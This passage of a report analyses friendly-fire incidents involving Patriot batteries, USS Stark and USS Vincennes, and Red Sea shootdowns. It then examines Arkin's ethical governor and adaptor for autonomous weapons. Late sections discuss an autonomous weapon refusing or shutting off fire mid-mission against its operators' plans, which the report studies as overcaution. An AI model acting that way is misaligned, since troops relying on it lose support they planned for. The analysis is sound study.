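The Air Force's decision fits the idea that wrong attacks can lead to disuse, but here the Air Force lost trust in a weapon that Army soldiers operated. A wrong attack endangered Air Force aircrew, while failing to intercept a missile mostly endangered troops on the ground. An organisation in that position may well set a higher threshold for firing than the troops would choose. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

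Other proposed changes would make attacks on friendly aircraft less likely without making it harder to fire at a missile. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado be modified to warn the crew in the cockpit of any IFF failure. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

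### How crews and pilots reacted

Pilots had begun to treat Patriots as a hazard. In his last email home, White described the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft apart and steered them clear of the Army's Patriot batteries. His father told Riggs that the loss of the Tornado was the only warning the Navy's pilots received. Neither the pilots nor the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait knew that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion.

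On the night White died, a second Patriot battery about 100 miles to the south had orders to fire at what appeared to be another missile. Its officers waited to check the flight data. The target was the F/A-18 flown by White's leader, and they held fire. They had more time than the crew at Karbala because they were further from the predicted impact.

The next day, the screens of the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and, according to Riggs's sources, had the authority to shoot. Its officers did not trust the system, so they did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

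This is the closest case in the Patriot record to operators abandoning a weapon they distrusted, and they seem to have been right. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, while Central Command counted 15 ballistic missiles that were engaged or deliberately left alone. Most of the missile symbols that crews saw were therefore false, and an operator who knew this had good reason to ignore a symbol that no other evidence supported. But if one of the fifteen tracks had been a real missile, the officers would have ignored it too. Their reaction also followed false alarms and a wrong attack rather than missed targets, so it is weak evidence of how crews would treat a Patriot that held fire too often.

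### Did crews trust Patriot without understanding it?

Hawley, who led the Army's human-factors study of the shootdowns, concludes that the Army "had trusted the system in a naïve manner" and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. After 1991, the Army had cut operator training and the experience level of its crews. Training consisted largely of set drills. He argues that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the console.

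Both official inquiries support much of this. The British board found that the Army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that the training did not focus on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought a largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist from the Army's investigation told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

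But the crews Riggs met do not sound naïve. They had seen false missiles on their screens for weeks before the invasion and were trying to learn how to recognise them. Their battalion commander had demanded an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer. When a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile, a soldier at its controls wondered at first whether the missile was real. If Riggs is right that there were hundreds of false tracks, then crews, commanders or the software must have screened out nearly all of them, because only two led to the loss of an aircraft.

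Both accounts can be true. The Army as an institution trusted Patriot's automatic mode, while its crews had doubts but no good way to act on them. They couldn't tell a false track from a real one in the seconds available, and the manufacturer's trainer couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice. A soldier who half believes that a missile is about to hit his own battery may fire even if he doesn't trust the screen much, because he will probably die if he waits and the missile is real.

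Coco notes that writers often cite the Tornado shootdown as an example of automation bias. It fits only partly, because his definition requires that the operators had, or could have found, other information. The Tornado had no working transponder to answer the battery's challenge, and the battery had neither the second set of codes nor a full view of the airspace. Better training might have made the battery's soldiers hesitate, but it would not have given them that information.

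The case also weakens the assumption that a person who approves each shot will catch the machine's mistakes. Scharre calls such approval "a natural fail-safe", but in the British account the crew decided to fire on the Tornado. People also make these mistakes without an automatic weapon. White was the only American the Patriots killed. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, reports that friendly fire caused 17% of all US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003.

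### Training and software since 2003

Hawley thinks the most important change after the war was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. The Army added another layer of oversight to firing decisions and built incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a target. They can then doubt one track without distrusting the whole weapon, which the officers facing fifteen missile symbols seem to have been unable to do.

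He also found that the Army had not lengthened training much, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In 2005 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote that to evaluate a Patriot battalion properly, testers must use simulators that load it with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The Army has kept updating the software, and one version went through a user test that began in May 2012, according to DOT&E, and ended in January 2013. But in 2017 Hawley reported that tests of upgrades still produced mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

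More human oversight also carries risks. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation and insist on managing each interception may be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive together. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control but also expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then need to let the system fire quickly at missiles while controlling it closely near aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode is badly suited to this because, as Hawley describes it, the mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence it. Even closer control near aircraft would not have saved White, because his jet never appeared on the battery's screen as an aircraft.

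### Friendly shootdowns in the war with Iran

On 2 March 2026 local time, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E jets over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment. If the report is correct, the incident differed from those of 2003 because a pilot, rather than a Patriot battery, fired at the jets.

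Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported for the Associated Press that on 4 December 2026 another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East, and that the F-16's pilot ejected safely. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile launches towards ships and American forces. No official has said that automation played a part in either case.

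## Warships that fired too late or too soon: Stark and Vincennes

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The officers of two American warships in the Persian Gulf had several minutes, and they made opposite mistakes. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and Stark's crew never fired. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Both ships carried a gun that could fire by itself, but neither crew had set it to do so.

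### Stark: eleven minutes without a shot

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking shipping in the Gulf, where Stark was patrolling international waters. Iraq was almost an American ally, and its aircraft flew over US warships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Iraqi fighters had flown 330 missions like this one in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked a US warship.

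Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings of fact but blacked out his opinions. The table follows his timeline, and two of the distances come from the Naval Institute's account.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar detects the Iraqi fighter 70 nautical miles away |
| 21:03 | At 43 miles, a radar operator asks to radio a standard warning, and the officer in charge says, "No, wait" |
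| 21:05 | At 32.5 miles, the fighter turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The fighter launches its first missile from 22.5 miles, and the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Stark radios two warnings, and the fighter launches its second missile |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The officer in charge, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, had expected the fighter to pass about four miles away. The captain, Glenn Brindel, was in his cabin, and nobody had told him that the radar had detected the fighter. When Moncrief finally ordered someone to the weapons control console, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up.

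Stark's last defence was Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. In automatic mode, it finds a target and fires without an order. In manual mode, it should still raise an alarm, but a person has to fire it. Sharp found it was in stand-by throughout the attack. Brindel said he had kept it in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. On either account, it could not fire by itself, and its operator had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the first missile hit.

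Crews have good reasons not to leave Phalanx on automatic. It picks targets by how they move and cannot identify friendly aircraft, so it could fire at the ship's own helicopter. Its bullets can also hit a ship near the target. In 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target.

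These reasons were weaker on the night of the attack. Stark was alone at its station, and a fighter passing four miles away would have been well outside the range of the Phalanx gun. The crew could have set the gun to automatic with little danger to a friendly Iraqi pilot, while still requiring an order to fire the ship's longer-range missiles.

The gun might not have stopped the Exocets, the French-made missiles that hit Stark. It had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March. The missiles also came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. Sharp nevertheless concluded that Stark's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

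The Naval Institute's article suggests that briefings had encouraged restraint, because shooting down an Iraqi aircraft by mistake would have been a political disaster. That could explain a high threshold for firing, but not the delay in sending a warning. Three days earlier, an Iraqi fighter had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards them. None of these steps risked hitting the aircraft by mistake, so they made sense even if an Iraqi attack was very unlikely. Stark's crew failed mainly by doing so little to find out what the fighter approaching them was doing, or to be ready if it attacked.

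The sailor watching Stark's receiver for enemy radar signals had switched off its audible missile alarm. He said later that it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. This part of the story does show the kind of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley attribute to an alarm threshold set too low. But the alarm might not have helped even if it had been on, because the receiver's software may have been out of date, and neither of its two operators saw a missile warning on the screen.

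### Vincennes: a correct track and a wrong belief

Vincennes had a much more capable system, Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many targets at once and help the crew engage them. In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) compared what Aegis had recorded on the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

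| | Recorded by Aegis | Believed or reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 450 knots |
| Transponder | A code in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a code in Mode II, a military mode, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
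| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide air route, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners usually followed |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis could not identify types | An F-14 |

The aircraft took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force and airlines shared. Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment across the control room. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the possible threat.

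The F-14 label probably came from a different aircraft's signal. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and used a separate device to read its transponder. The device did not follow the airliner automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept receiving signals from near the airport, where Fogarty thinks it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

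Fogarty could not fully explain the reports that the airliner was descending. One operator may have confused its altitude with its distance from the ship, which was decreasing. Navy medical specialists also suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. One sailor could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind, and this was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

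Aegis measured the flight correctly, but its design made the measurements easy to miss. The large screens could not show altitude. Rogers relied on spoken reports, and his air-defence officer passed them on without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one was heading for the ship and had not answered its warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged the same aircraft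 harmless. This is only a partial test of whether altitude mattered, because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

Silence on the radio was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency. The pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, 125 of them Iranian military and only two airliners. A crew used to those numbers could easily assume that a silent aircraft from Bandar Abbas was military, even though the airport had ten civilian flights scheduled that day. The numbers also left out the many airliners that crews had recognised without challenging them.

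Rogers's air-defence officer wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because Vincennes had detected no fighter radar. He fired at about ten miles. Waiting gave crews better information about each aircraft in the 1995 Patriot simulation, but the new information that reached Rogers was false.

The crew made this mistake, not an automatic weapon. Rogers turned a firing key, and another crew member pressed a button to authorise the launch. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, which prevented it from firing on its own, but the airliner never came close enough for the gun to engage it anyway.

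### Whether Stark made Vincennes more likely

After the attack on Stark, the Navy's commanders received revised rules of engagement. Crowe wrote that these clarified their authority to act against hostile intent and emphasised that they did "not have to be shot at before responding". In September 1987 the US also warned pilots that their aircraft could be at risk if they failed to answer its ships. The Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief, who left the service. Any captain sent to the Gulf in 1988 would have known that officers had been reprimanded for waiting too long.

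Fogarty lists Stark among the main reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. In the public version of the inquiry, the reasons Rogers recalled do not include Stark, although one entry is blank. He probably did think of Stark, but the inquiry does not show how much it influenced him.

The change in the rules was also smaller than it sounds. The earlier rules already required captains to protect their ships, and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." An officer who believed an F-14 was diving at his ship could have fired under either version. The false reports may therefore have mattered more than any change in how sure a captain had to be before firing.

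In the 14 months between the two events, Iranian mines had also damaged an American warship, and the two navies had fought a battle in April 1988. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The captain of Sides, working under the same rules on the same morning, did not see a threat. Fogarty reports no shootdown among the 150 challenges of the previous month, which is another reason for caution in linking the two events. Two disasters that people compare because they went wrong in opposite ways cannot show how the many other encounters changed after Stark.

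The two cases show why captains may set a threshold that others would not choose. Almost eight times as many people died in the mistaken attack by Vincennes as in the missile attack on Stark. On those numbers, a captain trying to minimise expected deaths should be about 89% sure that a target is hostile before firing. A missile might have killed far more people on Vincennes than the 37 who died on Stark, which would lower that figure. But Rogers's rules made the defence of his own ship his primary responsibility, while most of the harm from a wrong attack fell on people outside it. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the defence secretary, on Crowe's recommendation, told Crist to withdraw it.

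### Setting the threshold before the attack

A captain cannot weigh every target once missiles are close. At roughly the average speed of the first Exocet that hit Stark, a missile covers the last mile in about five seconds. A former Navy pilot writing in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) says even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, not counting time to think. She argues that humans control offensive weapons most meaningfully by deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. Aegis applies much the same idea to defence.

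In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how Aegis crews write such decisions into the system as "doctrine", a set of conditions and responses. The conditions can include a target's speed, altitude, distance and direction, and whether it answers an electronic challenge. In manual mode, people direct the engagement. Two intermediate modes automate more steps but still require a person to authorise the shot. The fourth mode, Auto-Special, fires at anything that meets the conditions unless someone stops it.

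A captain can combine these modes. Near a hostile coast, the captain might allow automatic fire at very fast objects just above the waves but require approval for anything at an airliner's altitude or on a civilian route. If intelligence warns of an attack, the captain might widen the automatic zone, then narrow it again when the danger passes. The manufacturer determines how well the radar works and which settings exist, but the captain decides how much evidence is enough to fire in a particular place. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, so its crews in 2003 were much less able to treat missiles and aircraft differently.

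The result depends on the conditions the captain chooses. A rule that required an aircraft to be descending would have spared Flight 655, because Aegis data showed that it was climbing. Under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings, the system would have shot it down, and no one in the control room would have had a chance to shout that it might be an airliner. An officer on Vincennes did shout this, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Automation would have kept the crew's misreading of the altitude from affecting the decision, but it would not have kept the captain from choosing bad conditions.

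Everyone also has to know which settings are in force. On Stark, Brindel believed the ship was at a higher state of alert than Moncrief and the weapons officer did, so the weapons officer had not prepared his console for that state. A captain who plans to switch on more automation as the danger grows can fail in the same way if the crew misses the change.

The harm a bad setting can do also depends on the weapon. Scharre argues that the damage a failing system could do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long people take to correct it. Phalanx can hit only targets within about a mile, where few airliners fly, but an Aegis missile can reach an aircraft many miles away, before anyone has seen it. So it can make sense to leave Phalanx on automatic while a person approves each missile launch, provided the crew keeps its own aircraft and nearby ships out of the gun's line of fire.

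### The Red Sea since 2024

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away, US officials told CNN. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired the missile. If the gun had been in stand-by, as Stark's was, the crew would have had only seconds to switch it on. Officials did not make clear whether the gun fired automatically or on an operator's command, so the event is stronger evidence for keeping the gun ready than for full automation.

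On 22 December that year, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to their aircraft carrier. The first missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the second missed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The carrier's group had earlier shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

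Investigators judged that the decisions to shoot were wrong given all the information available to the captain, according to a news account on Ubirata Online. He had lost track of the situation, and the team in his control room could not help him recover. The Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, Janes reported, meaning that too few people challenged a mistaken decision. As on Vincennes, people made the decision to fire, but this did not protect the F/A-18s because nobody gave the captain the right information in time.

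## Arkin's ethical governor: a robot designed to hold fire

Aegis tracked Flight 655 correctly, but officers under stress kept hearing that it was diving. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites the Vincennes shootdown as a kind of mistake machines could avoid, because software need not distort new information to fit an earlier belief. In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers currently do. The US Army Research Office supported the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM.

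Arkin's main proposal is the ethical governor, software that sits between a robot's decision to shoot and its weapons. He first described it in a 2007 technical report and named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor can only approve an attack the robot has already decided on, change how the robot carries it out, or block it.

### From a proposed attack to a decision

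In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe how the governor checks an attack proposed by the robot's ordinary control software. The governor turns reports from sensors and intelligence into simple statements, for example that the target is inside an approved zone or close to a hospital. It then compares these statements with stored prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The obligations, which specify the targets the robot must attack on the mission, come only from the rules of engagement.

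| Check, in order | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Has someone authorised force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need? | The robot cannot attack anything |
| Is the robot certain enough of what the target is? | It holds fire, and may move to get a better look |
| Is the attack free of every prohibition? | It holds fire, reports the rule and replans |
| Does at least one obligation apply? | It holds fire and continues its mission |
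| Can it attack without excessive harm to civilians? | It holds fire and continues its mission |

If the target is an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The fourth check makes the robot more cautious than a soldier, who may attack an enemy tank without a specific order to do so. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, justify it as making responsibility clear, because a person must have written down every reason for the robot to fire. But if a commander forgets to list rocket launchers, the robot will not fire on them, however reliably it can identify them, so a better sensor would not solve the problem.

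For the last check, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The acceptable harm depends on the target's military importance, which the prototype rates from 1 to 5. The governor accepts no civilian harm at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. The rating works much like C_missed in the cost rule from the first section, because it allows more harm when missing the target would matter more. The researchers invented these limits for the demonstration, and people would have to supply real ones.

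In one simulation, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects bomb release points that would damage either building, then approves one that spares both but could kill the people in the taxi. Arkin's robot therefore holds fire more readily than an ordinary armed drone would, but it still carries out some attacks that endanger civilians.

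The governor considers uncertainty about the target only in the second check, which applies a firing threshold. After that, it treats each statement as true or false. If the threshold is 90% and the robot is 95% confident that a bus is a tank, the governor applies the rules for tanks. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to recognise targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty, but concede that this is beyond current technology in most situations. Many of the mistakes made by the overconfident Air Force recogniser from the first section could have passed the second check.

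Missing information can also prevent an attack at one step and allow one at another. A robot that has not identified its target will hold fire, but it may attack if it has no information that the building next door is a school, because the prohibition on damaging schools will not apply.

### The funeral in the cemetery

In July 2006, an American Predator drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. The US military considered bombing them but decided not to after establishing that they were in a cemetery, probably at a funeral for fighters killed earlier that day, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. An Army officer told NBC that he and his colleagues had been excited to find the group, then frustrated to learn that the rules of engagement protected it.

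Arkin's team based a simulation on this case. A drone flies a set route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside two marked zones, one of which contains a cemetery. It finds fighters at a funeral there, and its control software, which the researchers programmed to attack any enemy it recognised, orders an attack. The governor then produces four relevant statements: the drone has identified the target, the target is a group of soldiers, the target is inside an approved zone, and the target is near a cultural landmark.

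The last of these matches a stored prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor stops there, without checking whether an obligation applies or how much damage a bomb would do. It sends a signal that blocks the weapons and reports to the human commander which rule the attack would have broken. The drone goes back to its mission. The governor reaches the same decision the commanders did in 2006.

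This was an easy test, because the simulation supplied the rule and the fact that the men were in a cemetery. In the real case, people watched the group for what the military called "a significant period of time" before they worked out where it was and what it was doing. Reaching conclusions like these is most of the difficulty, and the governor receives them as inputs.

Arkin's team classified the ban as a law of war, which made it a fixed prohibition. News reports described it as a rule of engagement, which commanders can waive for a sufficiently valuable target, according to NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*. NBC's example is the airstrike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, a month before the funeral. Commanders ordered it without knowing who else was in the house, and three women also died. Depending on how a programmer had classified the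 ban, a robot could therefore be unable to waive it even when a general could.

Lieutenant Colonel David Morrison, an Army intelligence officer, told NBC that the men spared at the funeral "lived to fight another day" and could harm soldiers and civilians, but commanders said they had no regrets. To judge whether sparing the funeral was over-cautious, one would need to know what the fighters did later and how Afghans would have reacted to an attack on a funeral.

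The military said only that it had decided not to strike "at that specific location and time", which left open an attack elsewhere. A robot that resumed its route would lose the group. But the governor also reports the problem and lets the robot replan, so it could follow the men until they left the cemetery. Holding fire would then delay the attack without losing the target.

The officers' frustration is some evidence of how operators react to a weapon that does not fire at an enemy they can see. But these officers knew the reason, and they blamed the rules and the decision rather than the drone. Officers might feel differently if software refused to fire, especially if they thought it had misread the scene.

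### A penalty for harm the robot did not expect

The governor is designed to prevent unlawful attacks. A second component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after an attack does more harm than expected. It keeps a score that Arkin's team calls "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. Operators can also raise the score by criticising the robot, and the score never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

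After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its earlier estimate, using its own sensors and reports from people nearby. If the harm was greater than expected, the adaptor raises the score by

a × (∞ × friendly casualties + 1 × civilian casualties + 50 × unexpected civilian casualties + 25 × unexpected damage to buildings).

The last two quantities measure how much the robot underestimated the harm, beyond what the target's importance allowed. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Because friendly casualties have infinite weight, even one raises the score to its maximum.

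In the demonstration, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium importance carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged, and the adaptor counts each kind of harm as one level worse than predicted. The score rises by 0.75 × (0 + 2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, which is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires instead, and again kills more civilians than it predicted. The score reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, though the helicopter can still watch and report.

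Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points are for the two deaths, and the other 56.25 are for failing to predict the harm. This makes some sense as a safety measure, because a robot whose estimates are wrong may repeat the mistake. But it also means a robot could kill as many civilians as it had predicted and lose none of its weapons. If the mission had been of high importance, the first strike would have added 38.5 points, and disarming the robot would have taken three such strikes instead of two.

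The adaptor makes the robot less dangerous to civilians by taking away its most destructive weapons first, which also makes it less effective. For a small convoy, the governor's prototype assumes a 90% chance of success with a 500-pound bomb, 20% with a Hellfire and 2% with the chain gun. Under these invented numbers, a robot that lost its bombs would go from destroying most small convoys to failing against most of them.

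The robot's score does not count missed targets. If the robot holds fire on a real enemy who then kills four soldiers, neither its score nor its behaviour changes. It can therefore become more cautious during a mission but never less so, even when the evidence shows that it is already too cautious. Arkin's team chose this deliberately because they wanted a robot "willing and able to throw down one's arms" when something unexpected happened.

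### Overriding the governor

An operator can override the governor in either direction, according to Arkin and colleagues.

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result | What the override requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | Robot cannot fire | |
| Hold fire | Override | Robot can fire | Two people, after a warning |
| Fire | None | Robot can fire | |
| Fire | Override | Robot cannot fire | One person, with immediate effect |

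To make the robot fire against the governor's decision, the operator must first read and tick each rule the attack would break. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's superior, must also approve. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. From that point, Arkin's team considers the robot an extension of the soldier rather than autonomous, and the soldier takes full responsibility for what it does.

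These steps should deter operators from overriding the governor out of anger or impatience, but they would take time that a patrol under fire may not have. Patriot batteries had a similar problem after the second shootdown, when they needed Air Force permission for every shot. Arkin's team also suggests leaving out this override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That would rule out errors by the operator, but the governor could still approve a wrong attack if the robot misidentified its target.

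The published design also has a technical flaw, a single override signal that reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator sees a child near the target and overrides the governor's permission to fire. If the governor then also detects the child and withdraws its permission, the signal would reverse that decision too, and the robot could fire. Separate commands for allowing and stopping an attack would avoid this. Patriot crews in 2003 had a similar problem with launchers that used one switch for two decisions.

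### A machine that need not protect itself

Soldiers often fire at doubtful targets because they could die if they wait. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them, and Rogers believed an F-14 was diving at his ship. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is doubtful, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. He also argues that robots should put civilian lives above their own survival, and that self-defence could not excuse a robot killing civilians.

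The cost rule shows why this could matter. Suppose a wrong attack does 10 units of harm. If a crew of four fails to fire at a real enemy, they will probably die, which is also 10 units of harm, so they should fire if they are more than 50% sure the target is an enemy. If a robot worth 0.1 units takes their place, the threshold rises to 10/10.1, or about 99%. The robot can be much more cautious because less is lost if it wrongly holds fire.

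Because a robot is expendable, it can also take risks to learn more about the target. Arkin's team suggests that when the robot's certainty is below the threshold, it could, for example, fly low over a suspicious vehicle or wait to see whether the people inside start shooting. The extra information could reduce both kinds of error, as could a second munition's look at the same object.

Now suppose the robot is escorting the same four soldiers. If it fails to fire at a real enemy, they may die, so a missed target again does 10 units of harm and the threshold returns to 50%. The robot has no life of its own to protect, but the soldiers are still in danger. Arkin and colleagues accept that a robot might have to defend soldiers under attack, but do not explain how far this should lower the certainty it needs before firing. The argument from self-preservation is therefore much stronger for a drone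 searching alone than for a robot guarding a convoy or a base.

Even a robot on its own may not be very expendable. McGrath's ship carried only a few TASMs, so he did not want to waste one on an empty stretch of sea, even though the missile had nobody on board. A unit with two armed robots and no prospect of replacements might not let either approach a suspected tank for a closer look.

Besides his argument about self-preservation, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Angry troops were about twice as likely to do so, and 17% of all respondents agreed that they should treat every civilian as an insurgent. A robot that follows fixed rules and has no anger could avoid this kind of abuse even if its sensors were no better than a soldier's eyes.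 It might not be better at avoiding mistakes like those of the Patriot crews, who were trying to follow the rules but had the wrong information.

Soldiers also hold fire more often than one might expect. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have disputed these figures. If they are roughly right, a robot could hold fire on many targets and still fire more often than the soldiers it replaced.

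### If the robot stops firing in the middle of a mission

Arkin hopes to protect civilians "ideally without erosion of mission performance". A stricter threshold for firing reduces that performance, so his hope depends on robots seeing better than soldiers do. He expects they will, because they can carry more kinds of sensors and combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

The adaptor creates a different problem, because it can disarm a robot while troops are depending on it. A platoon might advance into a village with a robot helicopter overhead, only for the helicopter's weapons to switch off after its first two attacks kill more civilians than predicted. The shutdown protects the people still in the village, and the robot's record is good reason for it. But the platoon planned its advance expecting air support, and may now be unable to withdraw safely. A limit that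 applied before the mission would at least have let the platoon plan differently.

The platoon's commander could override the adaptor, and in the demonstration the operator begins to do so after the robot has lost its weapons. If units overrode it routinely, the adaptor would do little except record who had done so. But units that could not override it might leave the robot at base and take a weapon that always fires on command.

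A unit could also keep the robot and remove the governor. Arkin's team describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", which would make it easier to add to existing robots but perhaps also easier to remove. If the unit removed it, excessive caution could lead to more wrong attacks, because the robot would stay in use without its restraints. Leaving the robot switched off would not have this effect unless crews replaced it with something less careful.

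### The critics and Arkin's replies

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, an early critic of autonomous weapons, argues in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that robots cannot distinguish combatants from civilians or make sure that the military advantage of an attack outweighs the harm to civilians. Arkin agrees that recognition is a "daunting" unsolved problem, but thinks robots will eventually be better at it than people.

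If Sharkey is right about recognition, the governor's behaviour would depend on how accurately the robot estimated its own uncertainty. An overconfident robot would attack civilians with the governor's approval, while one with accurate estimates would almost never reach the threshold for firing. The governor can reach a lawful decision only if its information about the target is good. Arkin's design avoids part of Sharkey's second problem by having people rate the importance of targets, but it still has to predict how many civilians an attack will harm. Arkin included the adaptor because those predictions may be wrong.

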